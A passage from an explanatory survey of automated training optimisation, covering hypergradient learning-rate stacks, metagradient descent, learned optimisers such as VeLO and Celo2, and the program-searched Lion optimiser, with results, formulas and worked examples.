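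In 2022, the researchers repeated the test on the image classifier and the Tolstoy model. Taller stacks again made the results less sensitive to the starting learning rate, and three-level stacks gave reasonable results for starting rates spanning several orders of magnitude. When the researchers adapted a larger image classifier to new categories with a starting rate of 10⁻⁶, the error was 91.5% without an upper optimiser and about 11% with one. Each level added only 1–2% to the running time.

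These larger tests provide less evidence about the top setting, because the researchers mainly varied the learning rate at the bottom. When they started the upper step sizes too high, training diverged on every network larger than the MNIST one. They therefore gave each level a smaller starting value than the level below it, using one set of values for starting learning rates up to 10⁻⁴ and another from 10⁻³ upwards. A user could apply this scheme to a new problem without searching, but the researchers found it by experimenting on a few networks. A stack also cannot correct a learning rate that starts far too high, because the run diverges before the upper levels can take effect.

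### Why the next loss is a poor guide

The one-step rule judges a learning rate by its effect on the very next loss. This exposes it to the short-horizon bias that Wu and colleagues identified. They analysed a bowl-shaped loss with noisy gradients. For one weight with curvature h, the learning rate that gives the lowest expected loss after the next step is

α = (1/h) · A/(A + σ²),

where A is the expected squared distance from the best weight and σ² measures the noise. Far from the best weight, this is almost the full Newton step, 1/h. Nearer to it, noise accounts for more of the gradient and the rate shrinks. Wu and colleagues proved that, with only one weight, choosing the best rate for each next step also gives the lowest loss at the end of the run.

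The result fails when many directions with different curvatures share one learning rate. Wu and colleagues tuned learning rate and momentum together in an example with 1,000 directions. After 250 steps, the expected loss was 63.86 with a greedy schedule, which minimised the loss at each next step, 42.19 with the best fixed settings, and 4.25 with a schedule optimised for the loss at step 250. The greedy schedule had cut the learning rate too early. Without noise, it did as well as the optimised schedule.

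The bias was also severe in neural networks. After 20,000 steps of training on MNIST, a schedule chosen for its results at 100 steps had a training loss over a thousand times higher than one chosen for the full length, although classification error differed less. When Wu and colleagues adjusted the settings during training by looking five steps ahead, the learning rate quickly fell to a very small value from every starting point. They tried to remove the noise by using the same batch for all five steps, but the learning rate then rose until training became unstable.

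The stacks of Chandra and colleagues worked even though they look only one step ahead. One likely reason is that they optimised the short-term score much less thoroughly than Wu and colleagues, who updated the settings 100 times for every ten steps of training. If κ is small, α follows that score only loosely and the bias has less effect. But people then have to choose κ well, because it controls how much of a misleading signal reaches the learning rate. Wu and colleagues warned that adjusting the outer optimiser could become "a roundabout way of tuning learning rates and momenta".

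### Differentiating through a whole run

The natural remedy is to use the loss at the end of training. Let u be the derivative of the current weights with respect to α. Differentiating the SGD update gives

u ← u − g − αHu,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. At the end of the run, the product of u and the final gradient is the meta-gradient. In a direction with curvature a, each step multiplies the old value of u by 1 − αa. If αa = 2.1, this factor is −1.1, and a thousand steps multiply u by about 10⁴¹.

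Networks often train close to this danger point, in a state called the edge of stability, where the largest curvature settles near 2/α and the factor is therefore close to −1. Ishikawa, Yokota and Karakida (2026), in *Measuring the local shape of learning-rate transfer curves*, found that the direct calculation of u still tends to diverge. They got a stable estimate by averaging the gradient and curvature over many steps, and it agreed with the slope they measured by training at neighbouring learning rates. They use the estimate to study trained models and have not yet turned it into a tuning method.

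The edge of stability is a problem for the one-step rule too. Each gradient there can point in nearly the opposite direction to the previous one, while the weights slowly drift towards flatter regions. The product g′·g would then be negative, and the rule would lower α even though the run was making progress.

Long runs can also be chaotic, meaning that a tiny change in a setting leads to very different final weights. In *Gradients are Not All You Need*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) trained small networks on MNIST with a learned optimiser and plotted the average loss against changes in the optimiser's weights. The curve was smooth after a few steps, but after more it became jagged in places, where the variance of the meta-gradient grew exponentially with the length of the run. They picked this example from ten candidates to show the problem clearly, and many other directions of change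 in the weights did not show it.

Averaging the jagged curve over small random changes made it smooth again. The jagged curve's derivative was exact at every point but useless as a guide to the overall shape. On such a curve, an estimate based only on loss values can be more accurate than one based on derivatives, though it becomes less effective as the number of settings grows. *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning* (2015) describes a simpler precaution, which was to start with small learning rates and stop the outer loop when the meta-gradient began to grow.

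Memory is also a problem. The formula for u needs a separate copy of u for every setting, which is fine for one learning rate but impossible for hundreds of thousands of settings. Backpropagation finds all the derivatives together, but it works backwards from the end of training, so it needs the intermediate results from every step. According to *Low-Variance Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with ES-Single* (2023), computation and memory both grow in proportion to the length of the run. Researchers often differentiate through short segments instead. This also limits exploding gradients but introduces bias, as *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (2018) explains. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) still uses segments much shorter than the full run, but with an estimator designed to avoid the bias.

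### Metagradient descent

In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) made exact meta-gradients practical for much larger models. Their algorithm, REPLAY, divides the training run into k segments and saves only the state at the start of each. It then works backwards from the last segment, rerunning the training in each one to recover the states it didn't save, and subdivides segments that are still too long.

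For a normal run of T steps, this requires storing about k·logₖT states and running 1 + logₖT times as many training steps. For T = 1,024 and k = 32, that is about 64 saved states instead of 1,024, and three times the training steps. With k = 2, it is about 20 saved states and eleven times the steps. Every repetition must be identical, so the researchers fix the order of the data and all other random choices. The backward calculation is also slower than usual because it differentiates through steps that themselves compute gradients.

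REPLAY solves the memory problem, but an exact derivative may still be useless. When Engstrom and colleagues applied it to standard training procedures, many of the meta-gradients were infinite, and in general they did not help improve the settings. The researchers therefore adjusted the training procedure until its results responded smoothly to small changes in the settings, a property they call metasmoothness.

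To measure it, they train three models: one with the original settings, one with a small change to them, and one with twice that change. They then check whether each weight moves in the same direction from the second model to the third as it did from the first to the second. The score, which ranges from −1 to 1, averages this agreement over the weights and counts those that move further more heavily. The score predicted well how much an outer loop could achieve with meta-gradients.

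For an image classifier, the researchers tried a list of modifications and kept the combination with the best score. Widening the layers, shrinking the network's final outputs, and moving the layers that rescale its internal signals all helped. The smoothest versions were nearly as accurate as the most accurate ones. So people had to redesign parts of the training procedure before the outer loop could tune it, and they chose from modifications they had thought of themselves.

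### Choosing data and schedules

Engstrom and colleagues mainly applied their method to choosing training data. The settings are the number of times each example appears in the data set. Because these are whole numbers, the loss has no derivative with respect to them, so the researchers ask how the final loss would change if one training step gave each example slightly more weight. They add a copy of an example if extra weight would lower the loss and remove one if it would raise the loss. Each round changes only a random selection of the examples, and then training starts again.

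They tested this on DataComp-small, a competition in which the organisers fix the training procedure and entrants select examples from a large pool of images with captions. The score is an average over 38 benchmarks. Metagradient descent beat the previous best method by about as much as that method had beaten training on random data. However, the meta-objective was the loss on examples similar to the competition's tests, some from the same sources, such as the training portion of ImageNet. The method therefore chose data to suit those tests, and different target examples might have led to a different selection.

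The researchers also selected data for teaching Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter language model, to follow instructions. Training on the selected data rather than all of it raised accuracy from 35.2% to 36.7% on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, and from 41.2% to 42.5% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. LESS, an earlier selection method, reached 35.2% and 41.8%. Accuracy has no useful gradient, so the outer loop minimised the model's loss on sample questions. It adjusted 270,679 counts using only a handful of these samples and showed signs of overfitting. The researchers used separate validation samples to choose settings such as the step size and the number of rounds.

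The same method can do harm if its user reverses the meta-objective. Engstrom and colleagues used it to alter 2.5% of a classifier's training images to raise the validation loss. Accuracy fell from 92% to 78%, whereas the strongest earlier attack had reduced it by less than one percentage point. The altered images also lowered the accuracy of a standard classifier, without the smoothing changes, from 92.8% to 82.6%.

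Finally, Engstrom and colleagues returned to the learning rate, representing a schedule by its values at evenly spaced points joined by straight lines. They started from a poor constant rate, and after 50 rounds the learned schedule matched the best of more than 1,000 conventional schedules from a grid search. Comparing 50 rounds with 1,000 schedules overstates the saving, because each round takes several times as much computation as a normal training run. The rounds also have to run one after another, while a grid search can run in parallel. The researchers advise against using the method for a few well-studied hyperparameters. They think it is more promising when there are too many hyperparameters for a grid search, such as a separate learning rate for every layer.

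### Metagradient descent in 2026

Recent follow-up work has mostly applied the method to data. *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (Thrush, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses meta-gradients to train a language model that generates training data for another model. The meta-gradients provide a separate reward for each text, based on how much that text helped. A simpler approach would train the second model on a whole generated data set and give the first model one reward for the result.

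To test how precisely this could control the second model, the researchers chose strange targets. In one experiment, the writer learned to paraphrase Wikipedia articles so that training GPT-2, an older language model, on the paraphrases would change its weights in the pattern of a QR code. In another, the target was a small image of the number 67. The writer produced a perfect image only when the meta-gradient covered 96 training steps with Adam, and only on a second attempt with different articles. Replacing Adam with SGD in the meta-gradient calculation made the method fail. With larger target models, the researchers could use only one training step per meta-gradient. They could choose almost any target that they could write as a differentiable score.

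*GUILD* (2026) uses REPLAY to decide for which tasks a robot needs more human demonstrations. Each calculation takes 10 to 15 minutes on four graphics processors. *GUILD* first trains the robot's control network normally for a while, then computes the meta-gradient only through the steps that follow. The researchers set the number of these steps by hand, using 50 for the smallest data sets and 75 or 100 for larger ones, with more if needed to cover all the data once.

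## VeLO and its successors: optimisers that are neural networks

Tuning the settings of SGD or Adam does not change the form of the update rule. A learned optimiser replaces that rule with a small neural network, which takes information about a weight as input and outputs the change to make. In a process called meta-training, an outer loop trains this network by using it to train many other models and evaluating the results. The designers hope to meta-train the optimiser once, so that other people can use it on new problems without tuning anything.

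Samy Bengio and colleagues experimented with simple learned rules in 1992. Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues revived the idea in 2016 with a recurrent network (one that carries a memory from step to step), which they meta-trained by backpropagating through the training run. Such optimisers worked poorly on large models and unfamiliar problems. *Learned Optimizers that Scale and Generalize* (Olga Wichrowska and colleagues, 2017) addressed both weaknesses with a hierarchy of networks and a varied set of small tasks. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues moved to more realistic tasks in 2020. *VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) used about a hundred times as much computation as the 2020 project and about a thousand times as many tasks.

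### From gradients to an update

Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, describe the small network on which VeLO and several of its successors build. At every training step, the optimiser assembles 39 numbers for each weight. They include the weight's current value, its gradient, three running averages of past gradients (over roughly the last 10, 100 and 1,000 steps) and a running average of the squared gradient, as in Adam. Others summarise the squared gradients in the same row and column of the weight's matrix, or show how many steps have passed. A network with two hidden layers of four units turns these numbers into a direction, d, and a magnitude, m, and the optimiser updates the weight:

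w ← w − 0.001 · d · e^(0.001·m)

This network has only 197 parameters of its own. The optimiser uses the same 197 for every weight in the model it trains, so the model can be any size. Such a network could learn roughly the same rule as Adam.

Metz and colleagues found that a network this small works well on a single task but lacks the capacity to do well on many different ones. Making it bigger would slow training, because it runs once for every weight. VeLO therefore adds a larger network that runs once for every tensor (a block of weights, such as one layer's matrix). For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, the small network runs a million times per step and the larger one runs once.

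The larger network is an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. It reads averages over the whole tensor, the fraction of the run completed, and whether the training loss has been rising or falling over various periods. The LSTMs for different tensors also share information. Each LSTM outputs a step size for its tensor and a set of mixing proportions, which VeLO uses to blend a set of ready-made small networks into the one it applies to that tensor. Different layers can therefore follow different rules, and a layer's rule can change during the run.

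VeLO's update takes about 46 times as long per weight as an SGD update. But the update is normally a small part of a training step, and Metz and colleagues estimated that VeLO would add only about 2% to the computation for a language model with 540 billion parameters. In their experiments, the overhead ranged from almost nothing to a doubling of the total.

### Meta-training by evolution strategies

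The outer loop has to find good values for the optimiser's own weights, θ. Since backpropagating through long runs is so unreliable, Metz and colleagues used evolution strategies, which need only the score at the end of each run. They add random noise ε to θ and train a model with the altered optimiser, then subtract the same noise and train the model again from the same starting weights on the same data. If M is the final loss, the estimate of the meta-gradient is the average over many such pairs of

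[M(θ + ε) − M(θ − ε)] · ε / (2σ²),

where σ is the typical size of the noise. Suppose θ is a single number, σ and ε are both 0.1, and the two runs end with losses of 2.0 and 2.2. The estimate is −0.2 × 0.1 / 0.02 = −1, so the loss falls as θ rises and the outer loop should increase θ. The averaging also smooths out the jaggedness of long runs, but each pair of runs yields only one noisy estimate.

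The researchers chose the training loss at the end of the run as the meta-objective. Most earlier projects had used the average loss during the run, but using the final loss produced optimisers that trained models to lower losses. It also meant that a run could stall or get worse in the middle without penalty. The meta-objective did not reward good results on new data.

The researchers wrote a program that generated training tasks at random. It picked a type of model, such as an image classifier or a small language model, and chose its width, depth, data set and other details. Some tasks involved training other learned optimisers. The program also altered many tasks, for example by rescaling the weights by up to a thousandfold or by delaying the gradients. Large tasks would have taken too much computation, so the researchers trained another neural network to predict how long each task would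 run and sampled the quick ones more often.

Losses on such different tasks are not comparable, so the researchers scaled every task's meta-gradient to the same length before averaging. They concede that there is then no well-defined meta-objective. In the earlier example with a shallow bowl and a steep one, the method would keep only the direction of each task's meta-gradient. Between 0.25 and 1, the shallow task raises the learning rate and the steep one lowers it. With equal shares, the two effects cancel everywhere in that range, while a 51% share for the shallow task would raise the rate to 1.

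Meta-training took about four weeks on up to roughly 4,000 of Google's TPU chips, and people intervened throughout. After 17 days on the smallest problems, they noticed that VeLO was overfitting to them and switched to larger ones. When some test runs diverged, they went back to an earlier version and doubled the number of tasks in each batch. Later they found that VeLO did badly on long runs, so they raised the maximum length from 20,000 to 200,000 steps. They often based their decisions on tenth-percentile performance, because they preferred decent results on every task to very fast training on a few. Metz and colleagues call the process "relatively ad-hoc and not easily replicated".

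### What VeLO could train

Metz and colleagues claimed that VeLO needs no hyperparameter tuning. They tested it on 83 tasks, each small enough to finish within an hour on one chip. VeLO beat Adam with a tuned learning rate on all of them, and on about half of them Adam needed more than four times as many steps to reach the same loss. On more than 85% of the tasks, one run with VeLO also beat the best of 1,000 NadamW configurations. But these tasks resembled the meta-training tasks. Metz and colleagues also compared the optimisers by steps rather than time, and only on training loss.

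VeLO also learned a step-size schedule that nobody programmed. Its steps grow quickly at the start of a run and shrink towards the end, and the loss drops sharply just before training stops.

VeLO's results were mixed on tasks less like those used in its meta-training. It did well on some unfamiliar types of model, including one that reconstructs three-dimensional scenes from photographs. On a language model with 100 million parameters, many runs diverged until the researchers added weight decay by hand, which introduced a hyperparameter to tune. On a model with eight billion parameters, VeLO did worse than an untuned hand-designed optimiser, despite using four times as much data per step. It generally fell behind on models with more than about 500 million parameters or runs of more than about 200,000 steps. In one reinforcement learning test, a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk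 when trained with Adam, but only to stand still when trained with VeLO.

### An independent test

*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) tested VeLO on four workloads from MLCommons, the organisation behind AlgoPerf. It disputed the claim that VeLO needs no tuning, because the user still has to choose the total number of steps. VeLO needs this total from the start to calculate how much of the run has passed, and a good value for one problem may be poor for another.

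VeLO was meta-trained to reduce training loss, but it did not do so faster than its rivals. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* reports a training speed score of 0.19 for VeLO and 1.00 for Adam, even though the rivals ran at their default settings, without tuning for these workloads. VeLO did not consistently find better solutions either, though it led on time to reach validation targets.

The versions of Adam in the test also used schedules that depend on the length of the run, which weakens the objection about the number of steps. The measure of speed may also have counted against VeLO. Metz and colleagues had compared losses at the end of a fixed run on six MLCommons workloads, and VeLO matched or beat the best of 20 Adam trials on five of them. An optimiser that makes much of its progress in the last few steps will look better on that test than on one that measures how soon it reaches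 a target. But this difference would matter to a user who doesn't know how long to train.

### Doing more with less meta-training

After VeLO, academic researchers looked for cheaper methods. Moudgil and colleagues argued in *Celo* (2025) that VeLO's need for so much computation made it impractical to improve. They meta-trained Celo in 24 GPU-hours, and in their tests on unfamiliar tasks it outperformed VeLO. Benjamin Thérien and colleagues combined learned optimisers with μP, the method for carrying settings over to wider networks, and called the result μLO. (VeLO's code requires JAX, a programming library from Google, but a later library called PyLO makes learned optimisers available in PyTorch.)

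Celo still did not work well on large models. Moudgil and colleagues blame its learned schedule, and in Celo2 they went back to a hand-designed one. Celo2's users also have to find a learning rate, which VeLO was supposed to make unnecessary. The network now determines only how to distribute a step of a given size among the weights of a tensor.

Meta-training took 4.5 GPU-hours, compared with nearly three million chip-hours for VeLO. The only tasks were four image datasets, shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, and runs lasted 100 to 2,000 steps. The researchers used persistent evolution strategies, which update the optimiser every 50 steps instead of waiting for the end of a run. To avoid favouring short-term gains, this method carries the half-trained models forward and keeps a running total of the noise it has added since the start of the run. A loss late in the run can therefore still count for or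 against a change the outer loop tried early on.

Celo2 remained stable when training a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times as large as the models in its meta-training. It did better there than AdamW and VeLO. On an image classifier trained for 50,000 steps, it reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps. On three Atari games, it scored about the same as AdamW, while VeLO stopped improving at much lower scores.

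The comparison with VeLO was not quite even, because VeLO ran in its self-tuning mode while the researchers tried seven learning rates for Celo2. The rate they used fell by a factor of 23, from 0.000464 for a language model with 30 million parameters to 0.00002 for the largest one, so the small model's rate would have been far too high for the largest.

### Learning from Adam and Muon

*Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, from July 2026, kept the existing networks and changed how they are meta-trained. Its method, ELO, is based on the observation that outer loops waste computation by always restarting from an untrained model. The optimiser soon learns to handle the early steps but is trained on few of the later ones, where long runs tend to fail. ELO saves each model at the point where its loss was lowest, just before progress stopped or the run diverged. The next run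 has an 80% chance of resuming from a saved model instead of starting with a new one.

On its own, this made meta-training unstable, because the optimiser faced difficult late stages before it had learned to make sensible updates. The researchers therefore had it imitate a hand-designed optimiser at first. If a is a number that rises from 0 to 1 during meta-training, the score to minimise is

(1 − a) × (difference from the expert's update) + a × (loss on the task).

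The model being trained also follows a blend of the two updates, with the expert's share falling as a rises. By the end, the model follows only the learned optimiser, whose updates can then differ from the expert's. The researchers weighted the direction of the expert's update at 0.7 and its size at 0.3. AdamW was the better expert for the simple network that treats each weight separately, and Muon was better for Celo2, which works on whole matrices.

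The gains were largest for the simple network. A vision transformer (a type of image classifier) trained by this network reached 32.1% accuracy after the network's ordinary meta-training and 75.2% with ELO, compared with 74.0% for AdamW. With Celo2, accuracy rose from 75.9% to 76.4%. Each optimiser kept the same architecture, so these gains came from people redesigning the meta-training. All the ELO versions took less than seven GPU-hours to meta-train.

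On language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters, Celo2 with ELO finished with a lower loss than tuned AdamW and Muon. On a model with 1.3 billion parameters, it still improved on the original Celo2 but did worse than Muon. The result on the largest model is probably the better guide to how ELO would do on a new problem, because the researchers had used the 30-million-parameter model to choose which expert to imitate and the 124-million-parameter one to decide how often runs should resume from a saved model. They acknowledge that their optimisers carry over to other model sizes less well than strong hand-designed ones, and think larger-scale meta-training or μP might help.

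### Recombining old gradients

Choi, Maulana and Jung (2026), in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, returned in October 2026 to the aim of an optimiser that works without tuning. Their network does not compute a separate change for every weight. It looks at averages of past gradients from different periods and decides how much each should count:

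update = −s · (a₁S₁ + a₂S₂ + a₃S₃ + …)

S₁ is the newest gradient, S₂ is an average of up to two older ones, S₃ is an average of up to four before those, and so on. The network sets the shares a₁, a₂ and so on, which add up to one, and the overall scale s. It sets these separately for each group of up to 256 weights. Momentum also combines new and old gradients, but its designers fixed how quickly the old ones fade, whereas this network can change the balance at every step.

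Because each period is twice as long as the last, six averages cover 63 steps and 18 cover more than 250,000. But each average takes up as much memory as the gradient, and a run of that length would need 18 of them, while Adam keeps two running averages.

The network has 37,389 parameters, and meta-training took 0.87 GPU-hours on four tiny models. The meta-objective was the loss on held-out data after each step, divided by the loss at the start. Choi and colleagues compared the network with other learned optimisers on 12 new tasks, without tuning any of the optimisers for individual tasks.

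| Optimiser | BERT-Tiny, loss | GPT-Tiny, loss | Vision transformer, accuracy | Nine graph models, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient recombination | 3.46 | 4.28 | 31.2% | 76.4% |
| VeLO | 3.85 | 4.23 | 35.2% | 75.4% |
| μLO | 3.81 | 4.54 | 20.5% | 76.4% |
| Celo2 | 5.16 | 4.54 | 15.9% | 74.5% |
| Adam, default settings | 3.78 | 4.29 | 25.4% | 73.8% |
| Adam, tuned for each task | 3.64 | 4.27 | 32.4% | 74.2% |

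VeLO beats Celo2 in every column, the reverse of what Moudgil and colleagues found. The models here are small, with at most seven million parameters, so they are closer to the tasks VeLO was meta-trained on. Celo2 was also run without the learning-rate search that its designers expect. Which optimiser is better depends on the size of the model and whether the user is prepared to tune.

The new method has the highest average gain over default Adam across the 12 tasks, at 5.3%, compared with 4.5% for VeLO. But the new method's advantage on language models depends partly on Adam. In the table's results, Adam trained the output layer and the embeddings, which turn words into numbers. When the learned optimiser trained every weight, its loss on BERT-Tiny rose from 3.46 to 3.76, about the same as Adam's.

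The two methods tied at a loss of 7.41 on BERT-Base, which has 109.5 million parameters. BERT-Tiny, which is about 25 times smaller, reached a loss of about 3.4 in its longest runs, which suggests that neither optimiser trained the larger model properly. The tie is therefore weak evidence of how the learned optimiser would do in a successful run.

### How much of the update is learned

Celo2 also leaves part of the model to a hand-designed rule, using AdamW to train the embeddings and the weights that do not form matrices. For the other weights, it applies further hand-designed steps to its network's output. It orthogonalises the output with the same Newton–Schulz formula as Muon, rescales the result to a standard size and adds ordinary weight decay. Users choose the learning rate, and a standard schedule raises and then lowers it during the run.

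Moudgil and colleagues ran one comparison that nearly isolates what the learned network contributes. They gave Celo2 and Muon the same scaling and the same treatment of the remaining weights, so the two differed only in what they orthogonalised, which was the running sum of gradients for Muon and the network's output for Celo2. On a language model with 124 million parameters, Celo2 was ahead for most of the run but finished with almost the same loss as Muon, 3.3559 compared with 3.3564.

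A version of Celo2 without orthogonalisation or AdamW also trained this model stably, but less well. Adding both parts after meta-training improved the optimiser, and including them during meta-training improved it further. The network can evidently learn to work with these parts, but people had to design and supply them.

The researchers also made many smaller design decisions, which they tested on a language model with 30 million parameters. The final design reached a loss of 3.81. Without randomly rescaled tasks in meta-training, the loss was 4.42. The researchers chose eight units for each hidden layer because four, the number in VeLO's small network, gave 4.13 and 16 gave 3.86. Leaving the network's output at its original size gave 3.96. These differences are far larger than the gap between Celo2 and Muon. Celo2's network was meta-trained without any text, but its designers chose its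 size, inputs and output scaling according to how well it trained a language model.

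## Lion: an optimiser found by program search and simplified by people

VeLO and its successors store their update rules as hundreds or thousands of numbers, which nobody can read as a formula. An outer loop can instead use an evolutionary search to find a rule written as a short program. The best-known result is Lion, an optimiser that researchers at Google and UCLA published in 2023.

### Evolving programs from nothing

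Lion's search grew out of *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020), a more ambitious attempt to evolve whole learning algorithms from empty programs. Each program had one part to set up its memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from the right answers. The researchers allowed 65 operations, most of them from high-school mathematics, and deliberately left out derivatives and machine learning concepts.

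The search kept a population of programs. In each cycle it removed the oldest one, drew a few others at random, copied the best of these and mutated the copy, for example by inserting an instruction or changing a constant. Even for simple linear regression, only about one random program in ten million beat a hand-designed method. This evolutionary search found such programs five times as often as random search did, and its advantage grew on harder problems.

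The number of tasks affected what kind of program the search found. When Real and colleagues scored programs on a single artificial task generated with a small neural network, the search found a program with that network's weights written into it. When they used 100 tasks, each needing different weights, it found a program that learned the weights by gradient descent.

In a freer search on pairs of image categories, the best program reached 84.1% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for a simple two-layer network. But people had to repair evolved programs before using them elsewhere. A program might set its learning rate by multiplying a vector in its memory by itself, only because the result happened to work well on the search tasks. The researchers had to find such lines by reading the code and replace them with tunable constants.

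### Starting from AdamW

In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) searched only for the update rule, starting from AdamW. Each candidate program received the weights, the gradient and the scheduled learning rate. It could also keep two variables from one step to the next, as AdamW does, so no program could need more memory than AdamW. A program could have any number of lines, each applying one of about 45 mathematical functions. Adding loops and conditional statements did not improve the results.

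A mutation inserted a line, deleted a line or changed one of a line's inputs. It could also rescale a constant, so the search adjusted hyperparameters along with the form of the rule. To test whether changing the form helped, the researchers ran another search that could mutate only AdamW's constants. That search did clearly worse, even with four times as much computation.

The search scored each program by the validation result of a tiny model trained with it. One proxy task was to train a three-layer image classifier on a tenth of ImageNet, with the pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. Another was to train a two-layer language model. Each task took up to 20 minutes on one TPU chip.

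A single search generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs, but about 89% of them did the same calculation as an earlier one, so the search could reuse the old score. The whole project took about 3,000 TPU-days, or 72,000 chip-hours. This is roughly a fortieth of what VeLO used, though chips of different generations are not equally fast.

### Choosing a program for larger models

The models Chen and colleagues wanted to train could take more than 10,000 times as much computation as the proxy tasks, so they tested promising programs on a task about 500 times larger than the proxies. In one search, results on the larger task began to worsen 15% of the way through, while the proxy score kept improving. In another, this happened 90% of the way through. Searches that began to overfit to the proxy tasks later tended to produce programs that worked better on large models.

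The search on proxy tasks produced candidate programs, and a series of increasingly large tests determined which one became Lion. A program that beat the baseline on a task ten times larger than the proxy moved on to one a hundred times larger, and so on.

The proxy tasks also influenced what kind of rule the search found. With less training data, it was more likely to find rules that protect against overfitting. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes a separate search that used training runs of only 500 steps. Its best rule forgets old gradients faster than Adam does, which may suit short runs better than long ones. (Like Lion, it uses the signs of numbers to compute the update.)

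### From 21 lines to six

The winning program had 21 lines. Automatic analysis removed those that had no effect on the output, which left 12. The most important of these amount to three calculations:

1. m = 0.1·g + 0.9·v
2. update = m / √(m²)
3. v = 1.109·m − 0.109·g

Here g is the gradient and v is a running average from earlier steps. People did the rest of the simplification. They deleted an arcsine and a limit on the size of the gradient because results were no worse without them. They also removed a hyperbolic cosine whose result the next step overwrote. The second calculation gives 1 if m is positive and −1 if m is negative, so they replaced it with the sign function.

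They then combined the first and third calculations into a single running average. Chen and colleagues rounded 1.109 to 1.1, and since 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99, the new average keeps 99% of its old value at each step, compared with 99.8% for the unrounded constants. Rounding therefore shortened the period the average covers from about 560 steps to roughly 100. Chen and colleagues describe the value 0.99 as a product of the search, but it also depends on how they rounded.

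### One step of Lion

The finished rule has six lines of code, or three formulas:

c = 0.9·m + 0.1·g

w ← w − η·(sign(c) + λ·w)

m ← 0.99·m + 0.01·g

The momentum m is now the long running average, η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. Suppose w = 0.5, m = 0.02, g = −0.3, η = 0.0001 and λ = 1. Then c = 0.018 − 0.03 = −0.012, and its sign is −1. The new weight is 0.5 − 0.0001 × (−1 + 0.5) = 0.50005, and the new momentum is 0.0198 − 0.003 = 0.0168.

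The momentum is still positive, but the newest gradient was large enough to reverse the direction of this step. A gradient of −30 would have produced the same step, though it would have changed the momentum much more. With a gradient of −0.1, c would have been positive and the weight would have fallen.

Apart from weight decay, Lion moves every weight by the full learning rate at every step, whereas Adam takes smaller steps when a weight's gradients keep changing sign. People who switch from AdamW therefore need a lower learning rate, η. They also have to raise the weight decay coefficient, λ, to keep the decay equally strong, because each step shrinks a weight by a fraction η·λ. *LionVote* (2026) follows Chen and colleagues' advice to make the learning rate three to ten times smaller and the weight decay three to ten times larger. For one image classifier, Chen and colleagues used η = 0.001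 and λ = 1 with AdamW, and η = 0.0001 and λ = 10 with Lion.

Lion stores one running average per weight instead of AdamW's two. In one case, this cut the number of chips needed to train a model from 16 to 8.

### The original results

Chen and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay for both Lion and the older optimisers. Lion's largest gains were on images.

| Test | Older optimiser | Lion |
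|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet accuracy | 76.34% (AdamW) | 76.45% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet accuracy | 75.48% (AdamW) | 77.44% |
| ViT-B/16 with heavily altered training images | 80.12% (AdamW) | 80.77% |
| BASIC-L, ImageNet accuracy without training on its labels | 85.7% (Adafactor) | 88.3% |
| Language model with 7.5 billion parameters, average over 21 language understanding tasks | 61.3 (Adafactor) | 61.7 |

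In an image generation test, Lion reached AdamW's final quality in 2.3 times fewer steps. On small collections of text, it trained language models up to twice as fast. But on 1.6 trillion tokens (words and word fragments), models trained with either optimiser predicted text equally well. Chen and colleagues concede that prediction quality is arguably a more reliable measure than the task scores in the table.

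They also tested whether Lion needs two different mixing proportions, 0.9 for the step and 0.99 for the momentum. Using the same proportion for both turns Lion into sign descent with momentum, an existing hand-designed method. On a small image classifier, that method scored about 78.2% with either value, compared with 78.9% for AdamW and 79.5% for Lion. The search had therefore found a small but useful change to a known method.

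Lion worked best with large batches, which make the gradient less noisy and its sign more reliable. The best batch size for one classifier was 4,096 images with Lion and 256 with AdamW. The search had not selected for this directly, since the proxy tasks used batches of only 64.

### Independent comparisons

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tuned 11 optimisers for language models, adjusting one hyperparameter at a time until no single change helped. Lion performed about as well as AdamW. It was at most 5% slower and sometimes slightly better, but it fell further behind as the models grew. Its best weight decay was about 0.6, compared with 0.1 for AdamW, so comparing them at the same value would have been unfair to one of them.

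The fastest optimisers, including Muon, were hand-designed methods that work on whole matrices. They were about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW on models with up to 520 million parameters. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon and a similar method called SOAP were only about 1.1 times as fast as AdamW. Wen and colleagues did not test Lion at that size.

Lion's results were more variable in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi, 2025). On a model with 124 million parameters, Lion did poorly with small batches but matched AdamW with large ones. It beat AdamW when the learning rate rose more slowly at the start of training. But Lion diverged at a high learning rate that worked for some other optimisers, and a slightly larger model needed half the peak rate. On a model with 720 million parameters, Lion did worse than AdamW even with large batches.

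Both studies contradict Chen and colleagues' finding that Lion's advantage on text grows with model size. Neither tests its advantage on images, where the original evidence was stronger.

Developers of large language models have shown more interest in Muon than in Lion. Bolatov, Riabinin and colleagues (2026) report in *LionMuon* that two large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V4, were trained with Muon or variants of it. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* tested Muon on much larger models than Wen and colleagues did, but did not include Lion.

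### What people can do with a readable rule

Because Lion is so short, people can prove things about it. For example, weight decay limits how large the weights can become. If a weight is no larger than 1/λ, either positive or negative, its size after the next step is at most

(1 − ηλ)·(1/λ) + η = 1/λ.

With λ = 10, a weight that starts between −0.1 and 0.1 can therefore never leave that range, whatever the gradients are. A similar guarantee for VeLO would have to hold for every possible output of its neural networks.

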